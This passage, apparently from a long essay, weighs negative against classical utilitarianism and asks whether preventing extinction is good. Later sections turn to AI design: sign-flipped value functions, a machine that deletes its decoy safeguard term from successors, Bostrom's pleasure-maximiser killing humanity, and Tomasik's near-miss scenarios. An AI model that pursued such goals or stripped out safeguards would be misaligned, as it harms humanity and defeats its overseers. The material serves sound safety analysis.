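Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million lives just below zero. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million of them, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion. This contradicts the first claim, and any other number in place of a million would lead to the same contradiction. So a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lives just below zero. By the second claim, adding a trillion wonderful lives to the world would be bad if enough lives just below zero were added with them. One tortured life is worse than all of those lives just below zero, so adding a trillion wonderful lives and one tortured life must also be bad. The same holds for any number of wonderful lives.

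Mogensen asks what we would have to accept to avoid this conclusion, which he doesn't endorse. The total view rejects the first claim, since it treats one life at −500 as being as bad as 5,000 lives at −0.1. Someone could instead deny that all populations can be ranked, but this helps little. It would still be true that ten billion tortured lives can't be made up for, and they would be only one in a billion billion of the 10^28 expected future people in an estimate Mogensen cites.

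The remaining option is to reject the second claim and hold that some lives are so good that no number of lives slightly worse than nothing can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind that gives each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for lesser pleasures and pains. The score for pleasures and pains decides between populations only when they are equal on the other score. Whether we accept the second claim also affects how we judge the present world. There are roughly 10,000 trillion ants, and if ants have welfare and their lives are slightly worse than nothing, then under the second claim they could outweigh everything good in human life.

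Even if Mogensen's argument succeeds, extinction might not be the better outcome. The threshold could be suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. His conclusion is also only about which outcome is better, so people could still have strong reasons of other kinds to keep humanity going.

### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

Ord starts with the strict view, imagining a joyful world without suffering whose inhabitants are about to lose almost all their happiness and be left with only muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian would see no reason to prevent this. A negative utilitarian who lets happiness break ties would prevent it, but would impose the same loss on everyone to spare one person the prick of a rose thorn.

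A threshold avoids both results, so Ord argues against it using small steps. He imagines a long series of pains, from a pinprick up to extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the one before, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With 1,000 steps, each 5% worse than the last, it would be about 10^21 times worse. A happy year can surely outweigh a pinprick, so some finite amount of happiness could outweigh a million people's agony.

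Anyone who keeps the threshold has to accept a sudden break. Perhaps one pain is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, or one more pinprick makes an outcome infinitely worse, or there is a limit to how much any amount of happiness is worth. Ord finds all of these very odd, but he admits that a determined opponent could accept one. Mogensen's first claim also needs such a break, because without one, enough mildly bad lives would be as bad as ten billion tortured ones. We therefore have to believe either that mild suffering can add up to something as bad as mass torture or that there is a sharp line somewhere between them, and neither belief is comfortable.

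Weighted views avoid these breaks, but Ord thinks it is hard to say what w measures. To claim that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, we need to measure both on one scale. If that scale measures moral value, a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so w is 1. He concludes that the scale must measure how much each affects a person's own well-being.

In a short video, Benthamite proposes a physical scale instead. One unit of happiness is that of the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is that of the most miserable brain that can be built from the same particles. This makes a weighted view coherent, but a classical utilitarian could accept many of its verdicts. If the worst possible experience is ten times as bad for someone as the best is good, the classical sum already reflects that. In the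 example, a classical utilitarian who puts the miserable lives at −50,000 instead of −500 will also judge the future slightly worse than nothing. Some disagreements about w may therefore be disagreements about how bad the worst lives are.

If well-being is the scale, Ord's main objection also applies. People often accept some suffering for greater happiness, as when they train at a gym or run for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. The exchange would be wrong on any view with w above 2, although it would benefit everyone and harm nobody.

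A negative utilitarian can partly avoid this problem by giving extra weight only to lives that are bad overall, so that people with good lives can still accept small discomforts, such as running for a bus, for a larger benefit. But the problem returns when there is risk. Suppose a billion people have exactly neutral lives, and a treatment would raise each of them to +50 with a probability of 99.9% and lower them to −500 otherwise. Each person has a reason to want the treatment, since their expected gain is 49.45, yet it is wrong on a view that gives bad lives 200 times the weight (w = 200). The best reply is probably that a million people would end up in misery and gain nothing from the others' good fortune. This reply is stronger when the gamble is risking extinction to create happy people, because future people can't agree to the risk in advance.

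Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, denies that positive well-being exists, which all these objections assume. He thinks that when people call an experience pleasant, they are comparing it with worse ones, and that even great successes in his own life have brought mainly relief. On this view, the happy people in the example have a well-being of zero at best, so nothing offsets the suffering of the rest. Ord calls it crazy to think that happiness contributes nothing to well-being. Knutsson accepts that others describe their experiences differently and is unsure what more either side could say.

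Ord also claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without caveats or references to work that challenges them. This claim does need a caveat, since the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held in 1955 that there are some evils no good can counterbalance. But a theory's popularity is weak evidence for or against it.

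### Emptying the world or replacing everyone in it

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that if someone could painlessly kill everyone, the theory would require them to do it. R. N. Smart made the objection in 1958, in the article that gave the theory its name. Hedenius had already raised it against his own view.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose ten billion people live in a paradise at +50 each, and someone can kill them all painlessly and replace them with ten billion others at +51. Total welfare rises from 500 billion to 510 billion, so a classical utilitarian has to approve. The philosopher Dale Jamieson discussed a similar argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's.

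A classical utilitarian might answer that their theory is less dangerous because killing everyone is right only if better-off beings take their place. Knutsson doubts that anyone can count the possible cases in a way that shows this. He also points out that killing everyone is sometimes right under classical utilitarianism but not under negative utilitarianism, because the replacements would have more happiness but also more suffering. He finds killing to prevent terrible suffering less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness, much as people accept putting down an injured animal but not killing a healthy animal to make room for a happier one.

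Both kinds of utilitarian can also answer that such killings would never be the best option in practice. Negative utilitarians can point out that if humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering, and another species might evolve and settle space with less concern for suffering than humans have. Knutsson adds that the technology most likely to kill everyone is advanced artificial intelligence, which might then create vastly more sentient beings. Both kinds of utilitarian can also recommend that people follow ordinary rules against killing because those rules usually have the best results. This makes both theories safer to live by, but under either one, killing everyone would still not be wrong if it really did have the best results.

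Knutsson's comparison is an objection to rejecting negative utilitarianism because of the killing and then adopting classical utilitarianism. It doesn't support negative utilitarianism, and someone who finds both results appalling has a reason to reject both theories. It also doesn't answer another objection, that an empty world isn't better than a flourishing one with a little suffering in it. Knutsson deliberately sets most of that question aside.

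Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, but offers new ones that he thinks have none. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Magnus Vinding argues that these have counterparts too, and that the counterparts are worse. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* revises negative utilitarianism by replacing the aim of minimising suffering with reducing the frustration of certain needs, including the need to keep one's autonomy. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, the revised theory calls for further ethical analysis rather than the end of sentient life.

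### A universe of pleasure with a preserve for humanity

Replacement could happen on a far larger scale. Bostrom uses the word "hedonium" for matter arranged in the best possible way to generate pleasure. An artificial intelligence that valued only pleasure might fill the universe with hedonium, and would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need to save resources. It is doubtful whether the result would contain people.

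*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes a passage of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a machine that has discovered that morality requires the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine would probably kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine uses everything except the Milky Way to produce pleasure. It would still have about a hundred billion galaxies, while humans and other animals could flourish in the Milky Way for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that the preference is consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

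Haggstrom disagrees because he thinks the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant to a choice that affects only the Milky Way. If the galaxy could hold 10^45 blissful beings and the preserve 10^24 thriving ones, then by the machine's standard, choosing the preserve would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. Pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because billions of people are still alive. Haggstrom nevertheless shares the preference for a preserve, which suggests that most of us don't really believe in maximising pleasure.

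Negative utilitarians would judge Bostrom's two options differently. If hedonium contains no suffering, a strict negative utilitarian considers a universe full of it exactly as good as an empty one. They would object instead to the preserve, since humans and animals living there would sometimes suffer.

Haggstrom also describes a case in which classical utilitarianism leads to an empty universe. Evolution may have given people a false belief that they are happy, when every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. If so, a machine that maximised pleasure minus suffering would exterminate everyone unless it found a way to raise the total above zero. Haggstrom doesn't claim that suffering does outweigh pleasure for everyone, but he sees no reason why it couldn't.

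### Whether preventing extinction makes the future better

If the future might be worse than nothing, it isn't obvious that people should try to prevent extinction. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that they should, on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They treat space settlement as the main case because it would involve by far the most beings.

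One model first assumes that humanity spreads into space much as it is today, along with its farmed and wild animals. Whether this future is good depends on how much animals count. In the model, it is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human on the first method and a hundredth on the second, so the second gives far more weight to the suffering of small wild animals.

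In their main argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that future people, if they have the power to shape the world as they wish, will deliberately create more happiness than misery. People who care about others usually want them to do well, and few want suffering for its own sake. Most suffering would therefore be a side effect, as it is on factory farms, which exist because people want meat.

This supports classical utilitarians more than negative ones. A civilisation could devote nearly all its efforts to happiness and still have one miserable life in a thousand, as in the example. Side effects can also matter more than intentions at large scales. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people would spread wildlife to a million Earth-like planets adds as much expected wild-animal suffering as one more Earth.

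People who value more than pleasure have another reason for doubt. If a good life needs knowledge, love, freedom and much else together, a life can easily lack some of these, while intense pain is bad on its own. Many possible futures might therefore contain little of what these people value and much of what they oppose.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer pessimists a further reason to prevent extinction: others might settle space instead of humans. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −1 and settlement by others at −x, and others would settle the same region with probability p if humans died out. Extinction then has an expected value of −p × x, so preventing it is better only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is 20%, the other settlers would have to be more than five times as bad as humans. They might be, but nobody has evidence about how kind other civilisations are. A species that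 evolved on Earth after humans would also be able to reach less of the universe, because it would start millions of years later.

If humanity survives, wiser descendants could decide against settling space should that be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this a real but fairly small reason to favor survival. People wise enough to hold back would probably have settled space in a decent way, while the cruel or indifferent people who would do the most damage wouldn't hold back.

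They conclude that reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral to extremely valuable, depending on the view. That seems right for classical utilitarians and for people who give suffering moderate extra weight, but it is much less secure for anyone with a very high w or a low threshold. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* responds to their article with further uncertainties, and an essay from the Sentience Institute reports growing doubt among longtermists that the expected value of human expansion is highly positive. Even someone who leans towards optimism should lower their estimate of the future's expected value to reflect this uncertainty. If the future has a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, its expected value is only 0.2.

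Uncertainty about w is harder to handle. Suppose someone is 90% confident that w is 1 and 10% confident that it is 1,000. The average is about 101, which makes the example future slightly worse than nothing. But this assumes that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views. If instead a unit of suffering matters equally on both views, happiness has an average weight of about 0.9 and suffering a weight of 1, so the same future is very good. The two theories don't determine which assumption to make, so averaging the theories can't settle the disagreement.

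### What both camps want

Classical and negative utilitarians often agree in practice. Ord thinks that almost all classical utilitarians would accept that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that many ways of reducing extinction risk also promote peace and cooperation between countries and make smaller catastrophes less likely. Those catastrophes could leave survivors with crueller values or push them into a reckless race to build dangerous technology. Both camps also have reasons to prevent an artificial intelligence with arbitrary goals from taking control, because it would probably settle space and might create suffering minds as tools. Some negative utilitarians are less sure, since human settlers might create just as many suffering minds.

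A negative view also doesn't give anyone a good reason to try to end humanity. An attempt would be far less likely to succeed than to cause a catastrophe that left survivors in a more violent world. It would also turn other people against the cause of reducing suffering and risk everyone's future on a moral theory that could be mistaken. Knutsson thinks both camps have strong tactical reasons to accommodate what others want, partly because doing so makes each more likely to achieve its most important aims.

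The example shows how much they could gain. Suppose some of the resources meant for a larger population could instead prevent all the miserable lives, leaving everyone at +50 but the population 1% smaller. For every 1,000 people in the original plan, total welfare would rise from 49,450 to 49,500, so a classical utilitarian would accept this without bargaining. With w at 200, the value would rise from −50,050 to 49,500. For a strict negative utilitarian, it would rise from −500 to 0.

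A classical utilitarian gains from preventing the misery only if doing so shrinks the population by less than about 1.1%. It might shrink the population by more, and a classical utilitarian would then need something in return, such as an end to negative utilitarians' opposition to settling space. Bostrom's preserve would be a much smaller sacrifice. For a classical utilitarian, giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion is as bad as an extra one-in-100-billion risk of losing everything, so the preserve would be worth offering if it made the project even slightly more likely to succeed.

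Such a deal is difficult because negative utilitarians would drop their opposition at the start, while the safeguards promised to them would have to work for as long as the civilisation lasted. They would have little influence over it once settlers had spread to other stars. They therefore have good reason to insist on the "cautious longtermism" that the Sentience Institute essay recommends, in which people make sure that the future is worth living in before they colonise the universe.

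## Why a design aimed at utopia may lie close to one that produces dystopia

People who agree about what makes a future good may still fail to bring it about. The argument for the trade assumes that failure probably won't produce anything worse than extinction. Most writing about this assumption concerns artificial intelligence, because anyone who builds a machine to shape the future has to specify what it should aim for, and a mistake in the specification could affect everything the machine has power over.

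### What "close" means

Almost identical instructions can produce futures of opposite value. Suppose a designer writes a rule that scores every possible future, giving a flourishing civilisation +100, an empty universe 0, and a universe full of torment −100. A powerful machine seeking the highest score will create the flourishing civilisation. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same machine will create the torment. The designer has already done the hard work of describing torment, because the rule has to cover the worst futures as well as the best.

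Now suppose the designer gives +100 to the flourishing civilisation and 0 to everything else, including the empty universe and the torment. A machine built to minimise the score would not favour torment over emptiness, because both score 0. So a rule that identifies the best outcome also identifies the worst only if it ranks bad outcomes against one another.

Two designs are close in this sense if a small change would turn one into the other, even if that change is unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives the example of a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34. It is very close to a calculator that gets −34, but this worries nobody, because engineers can prevent the error.

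### Staying away from fates worse than death

Yudkowsky calls a risk hyperexistential if it threatens an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. He compares such outcomes with a plain failure, in which a machine kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. He thinks anyone designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can, should keep it far from every design that would create a hyperexistential risk.

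Suppose designers stored V, a complete and correct account of what humans value, in a machine without being certain that it would pursue V as intended. Because V also identifies the worst outcome, it would make that outcome easier to reach. A single small fault could make the machine pursue −V instead. Anyone who wanted to threaten the machine could also use V to find the outcome it would try hardest to avoid, which could give them a reason to prepare that outcome.

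Yudkowsky accepts that any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Designers can't avoid this, so they have to concentrate on preventing errors, as the makers of calculators do. But he thinks they can stay far from designs that lead to a fate worse than death, because there are few of them. Keeping that distance would protect people even if the designers' other safety arguments were wrong.

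One apparent solution is to add a decoy term, W, so that the machine pursues U = V + W. W assigns its lowest value to the appearance of a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. Suppose that each sheet bearing the string scores −1,000, while the same materials could produce torment scoring at worst −1. If the sign of U were reversed, the machine would fill the universe with these sheets. Everyone would die, but the outcome would be no worse than a universe filled with paperclips.

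The decoy fails because a working machine would probably remove it. The machine aims to prevent such sheets from existing, and it could work out that nobody would ever make them if U didn't count them as terrible. The surest way to prevent them is therefore to leave W out of the goals of the next machine it builds. Someone with a harmless phobia that only blackmailers exploit has a similar reason to get rid of it. Without W, the worst outcome is again the one that V ranks lowest.

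Yudkowsky considers a repair in which W assigns negative value to some trivial event that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W wouldn't prevent the event, so the machine would have a reason to keep W. But W's weight must be small enough that the machine doesn't neglect V to prevent the event, and large enough that a reversed machine produces the event instead of working against V. Both are possible only if the event is easy to prevent and easy to produce in enormous quantities. The designers would have to get this balance right in a machine whose reliability they already doubt.

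Yudkowsky prefers to build a limited machine for a particular task and never give it a full account of human values, especially the part that ranks fates worse than death. The machine would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it wouldn't need a description of the worst ones. If it learned from examples, people could label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". Reversing its goal would then not lead it to anything worse than a universe full of paperclips. He warns that a machine might still reconstruct human values from what it had learned.

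*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a passage of fiction reposted on the AI Alignment Forum, includes the same principle in a list of rules for building a limited machine in a hurry. According to the passage, a machine that maximises human values already has the knowledge needed to minimise them and "lacks only the putative desire". Other rules on the list would limit the damage if this one failed. They call for a task bounded in space and time, and for a machine that stops searching once it finds an adequate solution. Even with its goal reversed, such a machine might stop well short of the worst outcome it could produce.

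This principle counts against the most direct way of pursuing the trade, which is to tell a powerful machine what a good future is and have it create one. A limited machine could still help humanity survive, leaving people to decide later what to do with the universe. If waiting were safe, the delay would lose very little value on the total view, but more on a person-affecting view.

### Two ways to miss narrowly

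Brian Tomasik develops a similar worry on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses "near miss" to mean an attempt to give a machine human values that almost succeeds and therefore causes great harm, whereas in industrial safety the term means an accident that almost happened but did no harm. A machine whose goals are almost human might create a great many creatures that can suffer, while one that makes paperclips would have no particular reason to.

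Tomasik illustrates this with two deliberately simple scenarios. In SignFlip, a machine has a perfect account of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so the machine spreads through the galaxies and fills them with whatever people consider most terrible. A more accurate account makes the result worse. If campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, for example, the machine would torment insects too. Tomasik hopes the scenario is unrealistic, although people do make sign errors. He suggests that designers could use error-correcting memory and have independent teams specify the goals.

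In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask a machine to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or other serious mental illnesses. Because the suffering is a by-product, each mind suffers far less than in SignFlip, but the machine repeats the mistake in every mind it makes. If each person in the larger future of the opening case had a welfare of −1 instead of 8, that future would be worth −125,000 instead of a million.

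Concern for more kinds of beings could also make this worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a machine might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many people who care about animals think a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a human. By their standards, a universe of miserable cows would contain more suffering than a universe of miserable people.

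Which utilitarian goal is safest depends on what goes wrong:

| Goal given to the machine | Result of a reversed sign | Result of a wrong idea of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict positive: create happiness | No happiness, but no aim of causing suffering | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |
| Classical: happiness minus suffering | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |
| Strict negative: minimise suffering | As much suffering as possible | No attempt to create happy minds |

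Classical and negative utilitarians agree that the worst possible future is a universe devoted entirely to torment, since it would have the most suffering and no happiness. Strict positive utilitarianism gives no weight to suffering, so reversing its goal wouldn't specifically favor torment. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for the view. But a machine that correctly pursued the original goal would still be unsafe, because it would be indifferent to any suffering that didn't reduce happiness.

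People can also cause near misses. Tomasik imagines an animal advocate named Anthony, who wants people to protect wildlife. He persuades Briana to care about animals, but she concludes that most wild animals suffer terribly and campaigns to shrink their habitats. By Anthony's values, it would have been better if she had taken up an unrelated hobby, such as stamp collecting. In a real case, Buddhist groups bought captive birds to set them free, and hunters waited to trap the birds again. But Tomasik thinks people are less likely than a machine to make the worst errors, because human brains are alike and very few people would want to create as much suffering as possible.

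### Why more alignment work could raise the risk at first

Alignment research tries to give machines goals that match those of the people who build them. Tomasik compares its effect on the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, which shows a tax raising no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. Without any alignment work, a machine's goals would be unrelated to human values, so there would be almost no chance of a near miss. Perfect alignment work would give the machine exactly the right goals, so the risk is highest somewhere between the two.

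A simple calculation produces a curve of this kind. Suppose that alignment work raises two probabilities together: the probability that a machine's goals resemble human values at all, and the probability that, if they do, they capture those values correctly. When both are 10%, the chance of a near miss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and the chance of success is 1%. When both are 50%, a near miss and success each have a 25% chance. When both are 90%, the chance of a near miss falls back to 9%, and the chance of success is 81%.

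In this example, going from 10% to 50% makes a near miss almost three times as likely but makes success 25 times as likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a near miss would be compared with how good success would be. Nobody knows which side of the peak humanity is on. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses could do more by supporting research on how to avoid them, including Yudkowsky's principle, than by trying to change the total amount of alignment work.

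Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than plain failures. The machine in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating minds in extreme agony, while a machine making paperclips might simulate people and animals in unbearable pain if the results were useful. Many near misses might also involve a mistaken idea of which things are conscious. A machine that made this mistake could create fewer conscious beings than one with human values, and so perhaps cause less suffering. But outcomes like SignFlip, even if very unlikely, could be terrible enough to make near misses the greater danger. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

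### How large a target dystopia is

Yudkowsky thinks a design aimed at utopia can be close to one that produces dystopia, even though very few designs would produce dystopia. In his view, most simple goals would lead a powerful machine to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, whereas the worst outcomes require a machine that singles out particular terrible states. Sotala and Gloor, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, expect futures designed to be good to be more likely than futures designed to be bad, because hardly anyone wants a bad future for its own sake.

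This argument applies to suffering that someone or something aims for. MisconfiguredMinds involves no such aim, and Sotala and Gloor describe other ways suffering could arise as a by-product. Pain may have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, and a machine might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. Many more designs could lead to futures of this kind, even if each being in them suffered less. Yudkowsky's limited machine would offer some protection because it would avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. Designing a machine not to rank fates worse than death wouldn't prevent these futures.

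### How large a target utopia is

The best futures may also be a small target. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a best feasible future as one that is better than 99.99% of the ways the future might go. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5.

On this scale, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. If a future that seems wonderful is worth less than 0.5, we should hope instead for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that hoping for that gamble doesn't make it permissible to choose it, since it may be wrong to impose such a risk on other people.

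They test the idea on what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals or artificial minds. Such a society could have a serious flaw that its members didn't notice, even though most of us would probably expect it to be close to the best humanity could achieve. Past societies practised slavery and denied women basic rights without most people seeing anything wrong.

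A design aimed at utopia might rest on a mistaken idea of well-being. A universe of blissful minds without friendship or knowledge is excellent if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if well-being requires more than pleasure. The design could also go wrong in how it treats artificial minds. Owning them as property may be a grave injustice, but if they get the vote and soon outnumber everyone else, people who think human values have special importance may regard the result as a disaster. There may be no policy that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

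Moorhouse and MacAskill use a model to show how much a single flaw could matter. They treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best humanity can expect, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good. Sotala and Gloor call the same general idea the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

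The result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, a typical future would be worth 0.5, and strength in one respect could make up for weakness in another. The average product also falls as the number of factors grows, from 0.25 with two to less than 0.001 with ten.

The model's factors cannot be negative, so it describes disappointing futures but not dystopias. Suppose instead that welfare can fall below zero, and that a civilisation scores −0.5 for welfare but 0.9 for size, stability, technology and control over its surroundings. The product is about −0.33. If it scored only 0.1 on the other four, the product would be −0.00005. The abilities a civilisation would need to build a vast utopia would then make its failure thousands of times worse.

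### Whether a smaller utopia would be enough

On the total view, even a common-sense utopia would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because it is small. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. If some uses of resources are far better than others, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way to come close to that future.

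There is little evidence about how much better the best uses are. In one small survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a few experiences may be far better or worse than the rest. But according to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), straw polls found that people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. *No Easy Eutopia* treats very large differences between uses as likely, while the later paper recommends agnosticism about their size.

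Someone might reply that value has an upper limit, so common-sense utopia already achieves most of what is possible. Forethought shares the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This intuition conflicts with the total view, which can recommend taking enormous risks.

But an upper limit doesn't necessarily make the target larger. Suppose good things and bad things have separate limits, and common-sense utopia around one star takes us at least halfway to the limit for good things. A civilisation spread over 10^22 star systems could then use one part in 10^22 of its resources for something terrible and be more than halfway to the limit for bad things. On this view, even a nearly perfect universe would not be mostly great.

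If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, another strange result follows. Imagine a million galaxies full of good things, a million full of equally bad things, and one star with a common-sense utopia. The galaxies cancel out, so this counts as a mostly-great future. Without the star, this universe would be only as good as extinction, and with slightly more bad in it, it would be worse than extinction. A utopia and a dystopia could then contain almost the same things, as well as come from almost the same instructions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a reason to doubt the view.

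Survival would also be very risky if there were a limit on how good things can get but not on how bad. If one star system is enough to come close to the upper limit but 10^22 systems could be filled with torment, the worst future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Forethought notes that even a one-in-10^22 chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. It treats this as a problem for the theory, not a reason to favour extinction.

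A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. If future people try to find out what is good and care enough to act on it, they may reach an excellent future that would almost never arise by accident. But they could also risk a near miss if they gave a detailed but imperfect goal to a machine they couldn't correct.

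### Futures between excellent and worthless

Bostrom has suggested maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Forethought argues that this rule leaves out a wide range of futures between the superb and the nearly worthless. If there were no futures in between, the best policy would be simply to make the superb ones more likely.

One reason to expect only two kinds of future is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to ideal. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares differently. If a quarter of the resources went to the best possible uses and the rest to almost worthless ones, the future would have about a quarter of its potential value.

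Forethought gives an example in which advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. If the future without this government has a value of 1, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 = 0.99,

while the expected value with the government is 0.95. Maxipok recommends the government, but accepting the risk of extinction is better in expectation. This is a modest version of the trade, in which people run a risk for a better future instead of a larger one.

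The example depends on the 5% loss being permanent. If the government collapsed after a century and left no lasting effects, the loss would be negligible compared with a risk of extinction. Forethought thinks permanent effects are plausible because people could use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely, or because groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them against anyone who came later.

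### What survival is worth if few futures are excellent

The earlier example of an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one comes from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). MacAskill adds that raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 12.5% and 1 × 10% both equal 10%. If the chance of survival were 99% and the future worth 1% of the best, making the future as good as possible would gain 9,801 times as much as removing the remaining risk.

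Improving the future has more room for gain than raising the chance of survival whenever that chance is higher than the future's value as a fraction of the best possible future. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill points out that if the future is worth 10% of the best, this part of his argument works at any existential risk below 90%. But more room for gain doesn't make the gain easier to achieve, and he regards this as the strongest objection to his view.

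A low percentage can also be misleading. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be bleak. It could be far happier than any society that has ever existed. Losing it would be terrible even if something much better had been possible.

These estimates matter to the trade mainly when people are gambling on a better future. Suppose that refusing the gamble leads to a future worth 0.1. If surviving it guaranteed a future worth 1, the gamble would be worth taking at any extinction risk below 90%. If survivors had only a 5% chance of that future and otherwise got one worth 0.1, surviving would be worth 0.145 on average, and the gamble would be worth taking only if the extinction risk were below 31%.

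Now add a 5% chance that survivors end up in a future as bad as the best is good. The average becomes

0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.09,

which is less than the value of refusing, so the gamble isn't worth taking even with no risk of extinction. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering between four and ten times as much weight as happiness. With a weight of four on the bad future, the average falls to −0.06, and surviving the gamble is worse in expectation than extinction.

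Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options that show how much the verdict can depend on the theory of value. The safer option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Their illustrative figures give these expected values, if eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia the worst:

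| Theory of value | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safer option | Ambitious option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Averaging the three results would overwhelmingly favour the safer option but, as with different weights on suffering, the average depends on how we put the theories on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the theories in pairs, assuming that a theory without limits and one with only an upper limit agree about how bad suffering is. Much more is then at stake in reaching the best future under the theory without limits, so the ambitious option comes out ahead.

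## How serious that closeness is

A small error could turn a design for utopia into one for dystopia. How much this matters depends on how likely the worst outcome is compared with the best, and on how bad the worst outcome would be compared with how good the best would be.

### A test for aiming at utopia

Let extinction have a value of 0, the best outcome +B and the worst −W. An attempt at utopia succeeds with probability s and produces the worst outcome, an inversion, with probability f. Suppose that any other result is worth nothing. The expected value of the attempt is

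s × B − f × W,

so it is better than extinction only if

f/s < B/W.

If the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good, W equals B, and the attempt is worth making whenever success is more likely than inversion. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness sets W at 100 × B, so inversion must be less than one-hundredth as likely as success. The risk of inversion must be below 0.5% if the chance of success is 50%, and below 0.01% if the chance of success is 1%.

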